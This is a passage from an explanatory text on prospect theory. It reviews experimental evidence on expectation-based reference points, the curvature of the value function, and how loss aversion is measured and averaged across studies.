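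In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin applied the model to gambles over money. When a risk comes as a surprise, the model agrees with prospect theory, including the prediction that people dislike insuring against losses. When people anticipate both the risk and the chance to insure, it predicts that they will avoid the risk. It also predicts that expecting to take a risk makes people less averse to it. With the same values of η and λ, consider an even chance of winning or losing $100. Someone who expected no change in their money values the gamble at ½ × 100 − ½ × 300 = −100, and refuses. Someone who expected to gamble but backed out would compare their unchanged wealth with the $100 they might have won and the $100 they might have lost, which also gives −100. Going ahead gives −100 too, so they are indifferent.

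### Counting zeros for money

In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), Abeler, Falk and colleagues tested the role of expectations by paying students in Bonn for a deliberately pointless task. The students counted the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, earned 20 cents for each correct table, and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One meant they would be paid what they had earned, and the other a fixed sum instead. The fixed sum was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60. The students opened their envelopes only after they had stopped working.

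In a standard model, the fixed sum shouldn't affect effort, because working longer never changes it. The same is true if people measure gains and losses from the money they arrived with. But if they measure from expectations, a student whose earnings differ from the fixed sum risks the disappointment of getting the smaller amount. Counting another table narrows the gap between the two amounts when earnings are below the fixed sum and widens it when they are above. With η at 1 and λ at 2, counting one more table is worth 15 cents below the fixed sum and 5 cents above it, compared with 10 cents without gain–loss utility. Some students should therefore stop exactly at the fixed sum.

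| | Fixed sum of €3 | Fixed sum of €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings when they stopped | €7.37 | €9.22 |
| Stopped at exactly €3 | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly €7 | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The students could have stopped at €3 or €7 just because the instructions kept mentioning these numbers. To check, Abeler and colleagues changed the envelopes to "5 euros plus acquired earnings" and "8 euros". Students could still avoid disappointment by stopping at €3, though that number no longer appeared, and 13.3% stopped there. In another version, students received their earnings with certainty and might get €3 on top. The €3 was as prominent as before, but stopping there no longer prevented disappointment, and only 3.3% did. Students who were more loss averse in choices between small lotteries also stopped closer to the fixed sum.

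These controls make the experiment persuasive, but later studies have given it less support. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments, including this one, and got a significant result in the original direction for 11. According to Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, the difference in average earnings replicated only weakly, although the new sample was much larger. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, varied expectations in another effort experiment. Under the theory, effort should move in one direction as expectations rise, but it went up and down.

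### Mugs and pens

Other tests use the endowment effect, people's tendency to prefer an object because they own it. If experimenters give some people a mug and others a pen, and later offer a swap, most people keep what they have. Kőszegi and Rabin attribute this to people expecting to keep what they were given. They suggest that experienced traders of sports cards show little of the effect because they expect to part with most of what they acquire.

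Keith Marzilli Ericson and Andreas Fuster (2011) tested this idea by telling people in advance how likely they were to be able to swap their item. Those with a small chance of swapping were more likely to want to keep it. In another experiment, people with an 80% chance of getting a free mug asked a higher price for it than people with a 10% chance. Camerer and colleagues repeated the mug experiment, and FORRT's replication database (*Expectations as Endowments*) records the attempt as failed because the result was not statistically significant. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) ran exchange experiments that were in theory equivalent to Ericson and Fuster's, but found no evidence that expectations set the reference point.

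The theory's predictions for these experiments depend on how people are assumed to choose a plan. Heffetz works out what it predicts for someone who starts with a mug and may be able to exchange it for a pen. With η at 1 and λ at 3, and no real prospect of a swap, the person keeps the mug as long as it is worth at least half as much to them as the pen. If people choose their preferred plan, this holds until the chance of a swap exceeds five in six, and the endowment effect begins to shrink only above that point. If they may settle on any personal equilibrium, the effect can shrink earlier or even reverse. An experiment that changes the chance of swapping and finds no difference may therefore be consistent with one version of the theory.

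Heffetz also suggests that an expectation has to "sink in" before it becomes a reference point. Someone who has counted on $100 for months won't get over losing it in five minutes, yet participants in an experiment often have only that long to absorb a new probability. He therefore had participants take part in repeated demonstrations of the relevant chances. This moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicts in two exchange experiments with 480 people, but made no clear difference in two effort experiments with 247 people. The idea may explain why earlier exchange experiments gave conflicting results, but it doesn't explain the results of the effort experiments.

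### Differences between people

All these tests assume that everyone is loss averse. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption could explain the mixed results, because people who care more about gains than losses should react to expectations in the opposite way.

In the first of two experiments, 500 participants in San Diego decided how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a line and otherwise got either a fixed $20 or nothing. The low condition had a 5% chance of $20 and a 45% chance of nothing, while the high condition had a 45% chance of $20 and a 5% chance of nothing. Each participant chose a number of lines for both conditions.

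We can work out the prediction from Kőszegi and Rabin's model if people compare the result with the expectations they hold after choosing how much to work. Let p be the chance of $20 and q the chance of nothing. As long as a person's possible earnings are between these sums, each extra dollar of earnings changes their gain–loss utility by

½η(λ − 1)(p − q).

Earning more reduces the disappointment of missing the $20 but increases the disappointment of ending up with nothing. For a loss-averse person, λ is above 1, so the term is positive in the high condition and negative in the low one, and the person should work more when expectations are high. If λ is below 1, the signs reverse, and the person should work less when expectations are high.

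The researchers therefore first measured each person's attitude to gains and losses by asking how much they would work for fixed and for uncertain pay per line. They took a similar measure in an exchange experiment with 1,024 people. In both experiments, about three quarters of participants were loss averse and about a quarter were gain-seeking. The more loss averse people were, the more strongly they tended to respond to expectations in the predicted direction. Gain-seeking people responded in the opposite direction in one experiment, as predicted, but in the other they responded in the same direction as everyone else, only less strongly.

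The study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues is the best recent evidence that expectations can shift the reference point, because the researchers measured people's attitudes before testing their reactions. Without those measurements, they would have found limited or no support for the theory. But the study doesn't show that a mixture of attitudes caused earlier studies to fail, since those studies did not measure attitudes in the same way. The researchers also found deviations that expectations could not explain, and suggest that current possessions and limited attention may play a part.

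In *Searching for the Reference Point* (2020), Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu had people in Moldova choose between gambles with prizes of up to a week's salary. They estimated which of several rules for setting the reference point best explained each person's choices, without trying to move that point. The most common reference points were current wealth and the largest amount a person could be sure of getting from the options on offer. In the business example, that amount is the sure 1,000 in the last row of the table. The researchers found little support for rules based on expectations.

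This result conflicts with Kőszegi and Rabin's theory less than it appears to. In their model, the reference point depends only on expectations formed before the choice, and a person who is shown an unfamiliar gamble in a laboratory has had no time to form any. That person's reference point would then be close to their current wealth. The theory does not explain as easily why so many people measured gains and losses from a sure amount they had just seen.

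### After a win or a loss

If people are slow to adapt to losses, as Kahneman and Tversky supposed, a recent loss should make them gamble more. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson tested this in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990) by asking people to choose whether to gamble after a win or a loss of $30.

| What had just happened | Choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
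| Won $30 | No change, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% |
| Lost $30 | No change, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% |
| Lost $30 | $10 for certain, or a 33% chance of $30 | 60% |

Thaler and Johnson called this boldness after a win the house-money effect, from gamblers' term for money won from a casino. People seem to treat a small loss after a win as a smaller win, so it hurts less than an ordinary loss. But this can't fully explain the boldness, because by the 1992 estimates, someone who sees the choice as $30 for certain or an even chance of $21 or $39 values the gamble at only about $28.40 and should still refuse it.

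The answers after a loss are harder to explain with a single reference point. If people still measured from their wealth before the loss, they were choosing between being $30 down and an even chance of being $21 or $39 down, and the gamble has the higher value under the 1992 estimates. Most refused it, as if they had already accepted the loss. But in the last row, most people took a gamble that could win back the whole $30. This makes sense if they were still measuring from before the loss, since the sure $10 would have left them $20 down. The same loss seems to have led to different reference points, depending on whether the next gamble offered a way to break even.

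Alex Imas proposed an explanation for such conflicting results in *The Realization Effect* (2016). Participants could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds on a lottery with a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. After the third round, some of those who had lost money had to hand it over, so their losses were realized. The others' losses stayed on paper until the end. People with paper losses then took more risk in the last round, while those with realized losses took less. Imas interprets this to mean that settling up closes the account and people start again from a new reference point, while an open account still gives them a chance to break even.

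Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber (2021) replicated this result and found the same difference after gains. People took more risk when they had not yet settled their earlier wins or losses. The difference appeared only with lotteries that combined a small chance of a large win with a large chance of a small loss. We would expect this if people gamble after a paper loss to break even, because only a large win can recover several earlier losses with one small stake.

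### Goals and targets

A goal can be a reference point even if a person neither owns what they are aiming for nor expects to get it. Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu proposed this in 1999, and FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points* lists a successful replication from 2024. The replication's clearest result was that people were more willing to make an effort when a goal was close than when it was far.

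Marathon runners behave in the same way. Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow, Devin Pope and George Wu examined almost ten million finishing times for *Reference-Dependent Preferences: Evidence from Marathon Runners* (2017). Far more runners finished just under round times, such as four hours, than just over them, partly because some sped up near the end. Prizes, pacesetters and qualifying times for other races did not explain the pattern. These runners are unlikely to have all expected to finish in exactly a round time, so the goal itself seems to matter. However, the shape of the value function can't be inferred from these times, because runners would also cluster below four hours if reaching the goal gave them a one-off burst of satisfaction, without any extra dislike of losses.

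In professional golf, each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need. Par does not affect prize money, which depends on total strokes over the tournament. Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer analysed more than 2.5 million putts in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011) and found that players still made putts to beat par about two percentage points less often than comparable putts to match it. Players seem to try harder to avoid going over par than to beat it.

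Goals and expectations can also coincide. Several studies of New York taxi drivers found that those who earned more early in the day tended to stop sooner, as if they had a daily target, although the researchers disagreed about how common this was. If the target were fixed, drivers would work less whenever pay was good, yet stadium vendors are more likely to work on days when they can expect to earn more, and bicycle messengers signed up for more shifts when experimenters raised their commission. Kőszegi and Rabin explain both patterns by assuming that the target is what the worker expected to earn. A driver who usually makes $200 may go home early after an unexpectedly good morning, but he will aim for $300 on a holiday when he expects to earn that much.

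### Can any choice refute the theory?

There are so many possible reference points that a researcher who chooses one after seeing the data can explain almost anything. In the business example, each answer fits two of the four rows. People's answers to Thaler and Johnson's questions about a $30 loss fit prospect theory only if they switched reference points between questions. Abeler and colleagues warn that a model may explain behaviour because of this freedom to choose the reference point, and not because its other assumptions are right.

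Kőszegi and Rabin wanted to remove that freedom. They aimed for a "zero-degrees-of-freedom" method for adding gains and losses to any standard economic model, but they admit that deciding which expectations count as recent still takes judgement. If the shopper has been thinking about the shoes for weeks, she compares the price with what she expected over that time, but if she first thinks of buying them when she sees them in the shop, she has only the price in front of her. The idea that expectations must sink in leaves more freedom, since nobody has an independent way to tell when they have.

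The objection is much weaker when researchers change the reference point themselves and leave the money and odds alone, as in the gift problems. In Bonn, when the fixed sum rose from €3 to €7, the cluster of students moved with it, as the theory had predicted. Such predictions can also fail, as one did for Gneezy and colleagues.

Each of these tests checks a particular rule for setting the reference point, and each rule has failed somewhere. Current wealth cannot explain the Bonn experiment, expectations explained the Moldova results poorly, and neither explains why marathon runners care so much about four hours. A failed rule doesn't refute the general idea that people value gains and losses, because another rule may work. But these failures mean that prospect theory cannot predict choices in a new situation without separate evidence about what people there compare their outcomes with.

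## Does sensitivity diminish for both gains and losses?

Even when researchers know the reference point, they can't read the shape of the value function directly from people's choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between losing €40 for certain and an even chance of losing €100. The gamble loses €50 on average, so this person is risk seeking. In expected utility theory, that would make the curve convex for losses. In prospect theory, it means only that

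v(−40) = w(.5)·v(−100).

*Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) uses an example to explain why risk seeking for losses is not enough to establish diminishing sensitivity to them. Suppose someone is indifferent between losing €40 for sure and a 50% chance of losing €100. If w(.5), the weight they give to a 50% chance, is .45, losing €40 hurts 45% as much as losing €100. The first euros lost hurt more than the later ones, so the curve is convex. If w(.5) is .38, losing €40 hurts only 38% as much, the later euros hurt more, and the curve is concave.

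One way around the problem is to leave out risk and ask people how large various gains and losses seem to them. Kahneman and Tversky first based their hypothesis on such answers. But Wakker and Deneffe point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that these ratings may not match the values that guide people's choices. The alternative is to design risky choices in which the decision weights cancel out.

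### One large sum or two smaller ones

Kahneman and Tversky tried to test this with Problem 13. Most people preferred a gamble with a 25% chance of winning 4,000 and a 25% chance of winning 2,000 to a single 25% chance of winning 6,000. When the sums were losses, most chose the 25% chance of losing 6,000. Every outcome has the same probability, so the weights cancel in the 1979 equation, and the choices imply that sensitivity diminishes for both gains and losses. Ruggeri et al. found the same two majorities in their pooled data from 19 countries.

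However, the weights cancel only under the 1979 rule. In cumulative prospect theory, the 4,000 has the weight w(.25), but the 2,000 has the smaller weight w(.5) − w(.25). The table uses the 1992 median estimates and omits λ for the losses.

| | One sum of 6,000 | Separate chances of 4,000 and 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | .291 × 2,112 ≈ 614 | .291 × 1,478 + .130 × 803 ≈ 534 |
| Losses | .294 × 2,112 ≈ 620 | .294 × 1,478 + .160 × 803 ≈ 563 |

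Multiplying the losses by 2.25 gives −1,395 for the single loss and −1,267 for the two smaller ones. The formulas thus predict that people will take the single gain and avoid the single loss, but most people chose the opposite both times. The error comes from the weights, since the 1979 rule with the same exponent of .88 would value the two smaller gains at about 663, making them the better option.

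The 1992 medians therefore can't explain these majorities. Perhaps the 1979 respondents had more sharply curved value functions than the later students, or did not weight outcomes by rank. They may also have used a simpler rule. Splitting the sum doubles the chance of winning or losing something, from 25% to 50%. Someone who mainly wants to win something and to avoid losing anything would make both majority choices, whatever the shape of their value function.

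Some of the students' answers in the 1992 experiment also suggest hardly any curvature. By their median answer, an even chance of $50 or $120 was as good as an even chance of $20 or $149. They wanted only $29 more on the larger gain to make up for $30 less on the smaller one, while the fitted formulas predict about $49. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the curvature for gains is slight.

### The tradeoff method

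Wakker and Deneffe devised a series of questions in which the weights cancel under both versions of prospect theory. In one experiment, they asked 14 finance researchers in Mannheim and 28 economics students in Maastricht to imagine choosing between two foreign investments. The returns depended on which of two candidates won an election, and the participants did not know either candidate's chances. For the researchers, the sums were in thousands of German marks:

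| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | ? |

The questions proceed in steps:

1. The person fills in the missing sum that would make the two investments equally good. The researchers' average answer was 215.
2. The person's own answer replaces the 100 in the common investment, and they fill in the missing sum again. The average was now 345.
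3. Two further rounds produced averages of 503 and 709.

In every round, choosing the new investment means getting 70 less if candidate 1 wins. The sum that the person fills in has to make up for this if candidate 2 wins. Let q be the decision weight of a victory for candidate 2, which always brings the larger return. The first answer, x₁, then implies that

q[v(x₁) − v(100)] = (1 − q)[v(80) − v(10)],

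and the second answer, x₂, implies that

q[v(x₂) − v(x₁)] = (1 − q)[v(80) − v(10)].

The right-hand sides are the same, so v(x₂) − v(x₁) = v(x₁) − v(100). Each person's answers divide the value scale into equal steps, provided the weight stays constant from one question to the next. The size of the weight and the actual probability don't matter. The researchers' averages rose by 115, 130, 158 and 206, so at higher sums it took more money to add the same value. If the value function were a straight line, these increases would have been equal.

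These averages exaggerate how curved the typical person's value function is, because people who gave very large answers influence them most. The middle average is only 40% of the way from 100 to the highest. When Wakker and Deneffe rescaled each person's answers from 0 to 1 before averaging, the middle answer averaged .475, compared with .5 for a straight value function. Of the 36 people with usable answers, seven had exactly straight value functions.

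The participants also answered a more traditional question about what chance of getting the highest sum, and otherwise 100, would be as good as getting x₁ for certain. Since x₁ is a quarter of the way up the value scale from 100 to the highest sum, someone who follows expected utility theory should say 25%, but the average answer was 36%. An analyst who assumed that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities would therefore have inferred a much more concave curve from the same people.

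The method's weakness is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors carry over. *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2009) estimates about a 40% chance that two neighbouring steps in a series of six differ in value by a factor of two. With real payments, participants could also exaggerate their early answers to make the later gambles more generous.

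### How curved is the value function?

Booij and colleagues put such questions to a representative Dutch panel. For losses, one option was an even chance of losing €50 or €32. The other was an even chance of losing €6 or a larger amount, which the respondent filled in. The average answer was €86, and each respondent then continued from their own answer as before. The series for gains started at €100. The table shows how much the average answer grew at each step.

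| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | €105 | €114 | €122 | €135 | €151 | €166 |
| Losses | €36 | €40 | €42 | €43 | €43 | €44 |

The steps widen in both series, so sensitivity diminishes for losses as well as for gains. The curvature is mild. Booij and colleagues estimated exponents of .86 for gains and .83 for losses, both reliably below 1 but not reliably different from each other. With an exponent of .83, a loss of €200 hurts about 1.8 times as much as a loss of €100.

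Many respondents found the task difficult. Only 814 of the 1,935 gave usable answers about gains and 690 about losses, and the researchers had to adjust their estimates for the people they left out. They also fitted one curve to everyone. *A parameter-free analysis of the utility of money for the general population* uses the same survey but examines each respondent separately. It finds even straighter curves, with average exponents of .94 for gains and .92 for losses.

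Abdellaoui and colleagues examined how many people have the curve shape that prospect theory assumes. They first used tradeoff questions to find the probability that had a decision weight of one half for each of 48 French economics students. The median was 60% for gains and 59% for losses. At this probability, a gamble is as good as a sure amount whose value is halfway between the values of the gamble's two outcomes. The researchers asked for this amount repeatedly, over smaller and smaller ranges, so they could trace each student's curve without assuming a formula.

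| | Convex for losses | Concave for losses | No clear shape for losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave for gains | 26 | 1 | 7 | 34 |
| Convex for gains | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| No clear shape for gains | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 4 | 11 | 48 |

Just over half of the students had curves with the full S shape, concave for gains and convex for losses. Only one had a curve that was concave throughout, as economists traditionally assume. But the criterion for gains was lenient. A curve counted as concave if its slope fell at four or more of seven points, which would happen about half the time if the slope rose and fell at random. When the researchers fitted power curves instead, 31 students had the S shape.

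In the same data, the median exponents were .72 for gains and .73 for losses, but they fell to .58 and .57 when the researchers ignored the weights and assumed expected utility. Older studies also assumed expected utility, including the studies of 30 business decision makers that Kahneman and Tversky cited in support of a curved value function. Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger, who reviewed these studies in 1979, found only three people who were risk averse over both gains and losses. But participants in such studies typically chose between a sure loss and a gamble with more than a one-in-three chance of a larger loss. People tend to underweight such chances, which makes the gamble more attractive and the curve for losses look more convex than it is. Even so, about 40% of participants in studies that assumed expected utility had concave curves for losses.

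In *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Abdellaoui (2000) used the tradeoff method to avoid this bias and still found concave curves for gains and convex ones for losses. The thesis *Parameter-free measurement of the utility function and loss aversion under prospect theory* (2007) reports the same pattern among portfolio managers. The exponents in the table differ considerably between studies.

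| Study | Participants | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 students | .88 | .88 |
| Abdellaoui | 40 people | .89 | .92 |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues | 48 students | .72 | .73 |
| Booij and colleagues | 814 people for gains, 690 for losses | .86 | .83 |
| Imai and colleagues | Average of many studies | .67 | .71 |

Some of the differences come from the methods. Booij and colleagues suspect that estimating the value function and the weights together, with restrictive formulas for both, makes some of the weights' effect appear as curvature. Imai and colleagues' 2025 average, the most recent in the table, includes many studies that do this, so it may overstate the curvature. But Abdellaoui and colleagues measured the curve without a formula and fitted the exponents afterwards, so this cannot explain their low exponents.

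### Weaker evidence for losses

The shape of the value curve varies more between people for losses than for gains. In the five tradeoff studies that Abdellaoui and colleagues reviewed, the most common curve for losses was convex, but only 24% to 47% of participants had one. Many others had straight or concave curves. The median exponents were between .84 and .97, close to the 1 that gives a straight line. This may be one reason the reflection effect replicated in only 73% of Ruggeri et al.'s tests.

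One explanation for the weaker curvature for losses is that two influences partly cancel there. People become less sensitive to numbers as the numbers grow, which makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses. But money also has practical uses, and someone who keeps losing it has to give up more and more important things. This second influence alone would make the curve concave everywhere, so it adds to the curvature for gains and offsets some of it for losses. The Dutch survey found about equal curvature on both sides, which doesn't support this explanation, but the explanation could still hold for losses large enough to change how people live.

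Kahneman and Tversky allowed for this by limiting their claim to losses that are not intolerable. Most of the French students' curves were still convex for losses of up to 100,000 francs, more than a year of their income. But those losses were imaginary, and Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge that real payments tend to reduce risk seeking. Laury and Holt's participants, who could lose money they had earned, were close to risk neutral for small losses. Booij and colleagues list two experiments with real incentives in which the exponent for losses was slightly above 1, which makes the curve concave, but also two in which it was .72 and .80, so real incentives don't always eliminate the convexity.

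People's willingness to buy insurance also seems to contradict a convex curve for losses, because the buyer accepts a sure loss to avoid a gamble. In Problem 9, Kahneman and Tversky tried to show that a concave curve doesn't explain insurance well either. They asked 95 Stanford students to imagine a policy that was barely worth its premium, then offered them a different one for half the price. If damage occurred, there was a 50% chance that the customer would pay the other half and the company would cover everything, and a 50% chance that the company would return the payment and cover nothing. Eighty percent of the students refused the offer.

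Anyone who maximizes expected utility with a concave curve should have accepted. Let p be the probability of damage, and set the utility of losing nothing at 1 and the utility of an uninsured loss at 0. Since the full policy is barely worth buying, paying its premium must have the same utility as going uninsured, 1 − p. The new policy has three possible results:

- With probability 1 − p there is no damage, and the customer has paid half the premium.
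- With probability p/2 the customer pays the full premium and the company covers the damage.
- With probability p/2 the customer bears the whole loss.

If h is the utility of having paid half the premium, the new policy is better when

(1 − p)h + (p/2)(1 − p) > 1 − p,

which simplifies to h > 1 − p/2. The right-hand side is halfway between the utility of paying nothing and that of paying the full premium. A concave curve lies above this midpoint, so the new policy must be better. A convex curve lies below it, and the customer should refuse.

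The students' refusals are thus evidence against a concave utility curve, but they don't establish that the value function is convex. Prospect theory predicts the refusals even with a straight value function, provided that halving a small probability reduces its weight by less than half. In the theory, people buy ordinary insurance because they overweight small probabilities, as in the fourfold pattern.

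### Gambles with both gains and losses

Most measurements of curvature use gambles with only gains or only losses, but investments usually involve both. In *Prospect Theory: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2002), Moshe Levy and Haim Levy used mixed gambles and concluded that most people do not have an S-shaped value function. In one problem, participants had invested $10,000 and chose between two stocks:

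- Stock F had an even chance of gaining $4,500 or losing $3,000.
- Stock G had a 75% chance of gaining $3,000 and a 25% chance of losing $6,000.

Both stocks have an expected gain of $750, and about 70% of participants chose F. Levy and Levy argued that nobody with an S-shaped curve should choose it. If the curve is concave for gains, $4,500 is worth at most one and a half times as much as $3,000, so a 50% chance of $4,500 is worth no more than a 75% chance of $3,000. If it is convex for losses, losing $6,000 hurts at most twice as much as losing $3,000, so a 25% chance of the larger loss hurts no more than a 50% chance of the smaller one. Stock G is therefore at least as good for both gains and losses, however strongly the person dislikes losses. Levy and Levy inferred that most people's curves bend the opposite way, convex for gains and concave for losses, as Markowitz's curve does near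 zero.

Wakker replied in 2003 that this argument multiplies values by plain probabilities, while prospect theory uses decision weights. The 1992 estimates illustrate the difference:

| | Stock F | Stock G |
|---|---|---|
| Value with plain probabilities | −471 | −327 |
| Value with decision weights | −483 | −743 |

The weights make G much less attractive by reducing its 75% chance of a gain to .57 and raising its 25% chance of a loss to .29. Prospect theory therefore predicts the majority's choice of F. Wakker's reply removes the objection, but the choice doesn't support the S shape either, because a value function made of two straight lines, with the same weights and loss aversion, also gives F a higher value than G (−1,172 versus −2,258).

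### Curvature and the size of the stakes

Scholten and Read's evidence that people grow more cautious about gains as the sums increase is a more serious problem for the standard formula. With a power curve, multiplying all the stakes by the same amount doesn't change which option a person prefers. By the 1992 estimates, a one-in-ten chance of a prize is worth .19 times the prize's value, while a tenth of the prize for certain is worth .13 times its value. Someone with these parameters would therefore choose a one-in-ten chance of $1 over a sure 10 cents, and a one-in-ten chance of $10 million over a sure $1 million. Markowitz's acquaintances chose the gamble in the first case and the sure million in the second.

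Tversky and Kahneman's data contain a hint of the same change. Their students' median valuation of a 10% chance of winning $50 was $9, or 18% of the prize. For a 10% chance of winning $200, it was $20, or 10% of the prize. Across all their gambles for gains, valuations rose a little more slowly than the stakes. There was no such tendency for losses.

A value function that flattens more quickly at large sums can explain the change from gambling to taking the sure amount. Take v(x) = ln(1 + x/1,000), which is almost straight for a few dollars. A sure 10 cents then has about a tenth of the value of $1, which is less than the .19 weight on a one-in-ten chance, so the person gambles. But a sure $1 million has 75% of the value of $10 million, so the person takes the million. The person switches at a prize of about $2,850. This curve is concave for all gains, so diminishing sensitivity can account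 for Markowitz's answers about one-in-ten chances without a convex stretch near zero, even though the power formula cannot.

The same curve can't explain why Hogarth and Einhorn's respondents tended to gamble for small gains at even odds. That pattern requires either a value function that is convex for small gains or decision weights that change with the stakes.

The Dutch survey gives no sign that curvature increases with the stakes. Booij and colleagues randomly assigned some respondents to a version with all sums multiplied by ten, which raised their average answers about gains to as much as about €7,400. If sensitivity diminished faster at larger sums than a power curve implies, the exponent for gains should have been lower in this group. It was .07 higher, although the analysis of individual respondents found no difference. The exponent for losses did not appear to depend on the stakes.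 Something other than curvature may therefore contribute to the effect of stakes. Khaw, Li and Woodford attribute the effect to imprecision in how people perceive numbers.

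## Do losses count for more than gains?

Kahneman and Tversky inferred that a loss counts for more than an equal gain, −v(−x) > v(x), because people dislike even chances to win or lose the same sum. This inference is less secure in the 1992 version of the theory, which allows the same probability to have different weights for gains and losses. The estimated weights for a 50% chance are .421 for a gain and .454 for a loss. With these weights, a person would refuse the bet whenever −v(−x)/v(x) is greater than .421/.454, or .93, so even someone who cared slightly less about losses than about gains could refuse.

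Expected utility theory also implies that a loss counts for more than an equal gain, because a concave curve is steeper below any point than above it. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, calculate the difference for a person whose utility is the square root of wealth. If the person has €1,000, losing €100 lowers utility 1.05 times as much as winning €100 raises it. If they have only €100, the ratio is 2.4. But for a €6 bet and wealth of €1,000, it is 1.003. Loss aversion is the claim that the ratio stays well above 1 even for small sums. Rabin's theorem shows that a concave utility of wealth cannot plausibly explain a ratio that high for small sums.

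### What λ measures

Researchers define the coefficient λ in several ways. One definition, suggested by the 1979 argument, is the ratio of values at equal amounts, −v(−x)/v(x), which may differ from one amount to another. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, λ is this ratio at one unit of money. In 2005, Köbberling and Wakker proposed dividing the slope just below the reference point by the slope just above it, which measures how sharp the kink is.

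*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) connects the ratio of values with the ratio of slopes. If a person dislikes every even bet, then −v(−x) > v(x) for every positive x. Dividing both sides by x and letting x shrink to zero turns the values into slopes. This shows only that the curve is at least as steep for losses as for gains at zero. Suppose a gain of x has value x and a loss of x has value −(x + x²/100). This person refuses every even bet, yet the curve has no kink at zero. The ratio of values is 2 at $100 but only 1.06 at $6, and it approaches 1 as x shrinks to zero.

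A single bet can therefore produce very different estimates of λ. The median student in the 1992 experiment would accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $202. The table shows what this answer implies for λ.

| Assumed value function | Decision weights | Definition | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight lines | Equal | Any | 2.02 |
| Exponent of .88 for gains and losses | Equal | Any | 1.86 |
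| Exponent of .88 for gains and losses | .421 and .454 | Any | 1.72 |
| Exponents of .86 for gains and .83 for losses | Equal | Values at $100 | 1.83 |
| Exponents of .86 for gains and .83 for losses | Equal | Values at $1 | 2.10 |
| Exponents of .86 for gains and .83 for losses | Equal | Slopes at zero | Infinite |

The last three rows describe the same curve, with the exponents that Booij and colleagues estimated in the Netherlands. When the exponents differ, the ratio changes with the amount, so λ depends on the unit of money. If the money is measured in cents, the 2.10 becomes 2.41. Equal exponents avoid this problem, which is one reason many researchers assume them.

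The definition can also affect comparisons between groups. Bouchouicha and colleagues (2019) looked for gender differences in data from almost 3,000 students in 30 countries, using four common definitions. According to *Gender effects for loss aversion* (2024), their results depended on the definition, even though they used the same data and formulas throughout.

### The average of 607 estimates

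Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, looked for every empirical paper that estimated λ. They found 1,547 papers and kept 150, from 1992 to 2017. Most of the studies used money, and about half recruited participants from universities.

The statistical model that combines the 607 estimates gives less influence to imprecise ones. In its simplest version, it replaces each reported estimate λᵢ by

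(1 − ω)λᵢ + ωλ₀, where ω = s²/(s² + τ²).

Here λ₀ is the overall average, s is the standard error of the estimate, and τ measures how much the true values differ between estimates. In this version λ₀ is 1.81 and τ is about .75. If a study reports a λ of 4 with a standard error of .75, ω is one half and the model moves the estimate halfway to the average, to about 2.9. With a standard error of .15, the estimate would move only to about 3.9.

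The simplest version treats all estimates as independent, although one paper supplied 53 of them. It also assumes that true values are distributed symmetrically, even though the reported ones have a long tail of high numbers. In the preferred version, each paper's estimates vary around its own underlying λ, and these underlying values follow a skewed distribution. This raises the average λ to 1.955, with a 95% probability that it lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

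That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. Values vary much more between papers, with a standard deviation of about 0.74. If the model is right, 95% of papers have underlying values between about 0.9 and 3.8. In an earlier version of the analysis, the recorded features of the studies, such as the task, the participants and the country, explained only 14% of the variance.

Estimates did depend on how researchers summarized their participants. λ averaged 1.73 in studies that reported the median person's value and 2.40 in studies that reported the mean across individuals. The mean is misleading here because λ is a ratio. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another does the opposite, their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, and the mean is 1.25 even though the two attitudes balance exactly. A typical participant's λ is therefore probably closer to 1.7 than to 2.

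The average would also be too high if researchers or journals favoured results that showed loss aversion. To check, Brown and colleagues plotted the estimates against their precision. Without such bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the average, but many were far above it and hardly any were far below. Some of this asymmetry would appear even without bias, because λ cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. The asymmetry was also weaker among medians.

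The plot also had a second warning sign, a cluster of very precise estimates close to 1. This could mean that the true value is about 1 and that less precise studies were published only when they found a higher one. Brown and colleagues consider this unlikely because the cluster appeared only among papers that reported standard errors, and journals have no obvious reason to apply such a bias only to those papers. They suggest instead that skewed data produce misleadingly small standard errors when λ is low.

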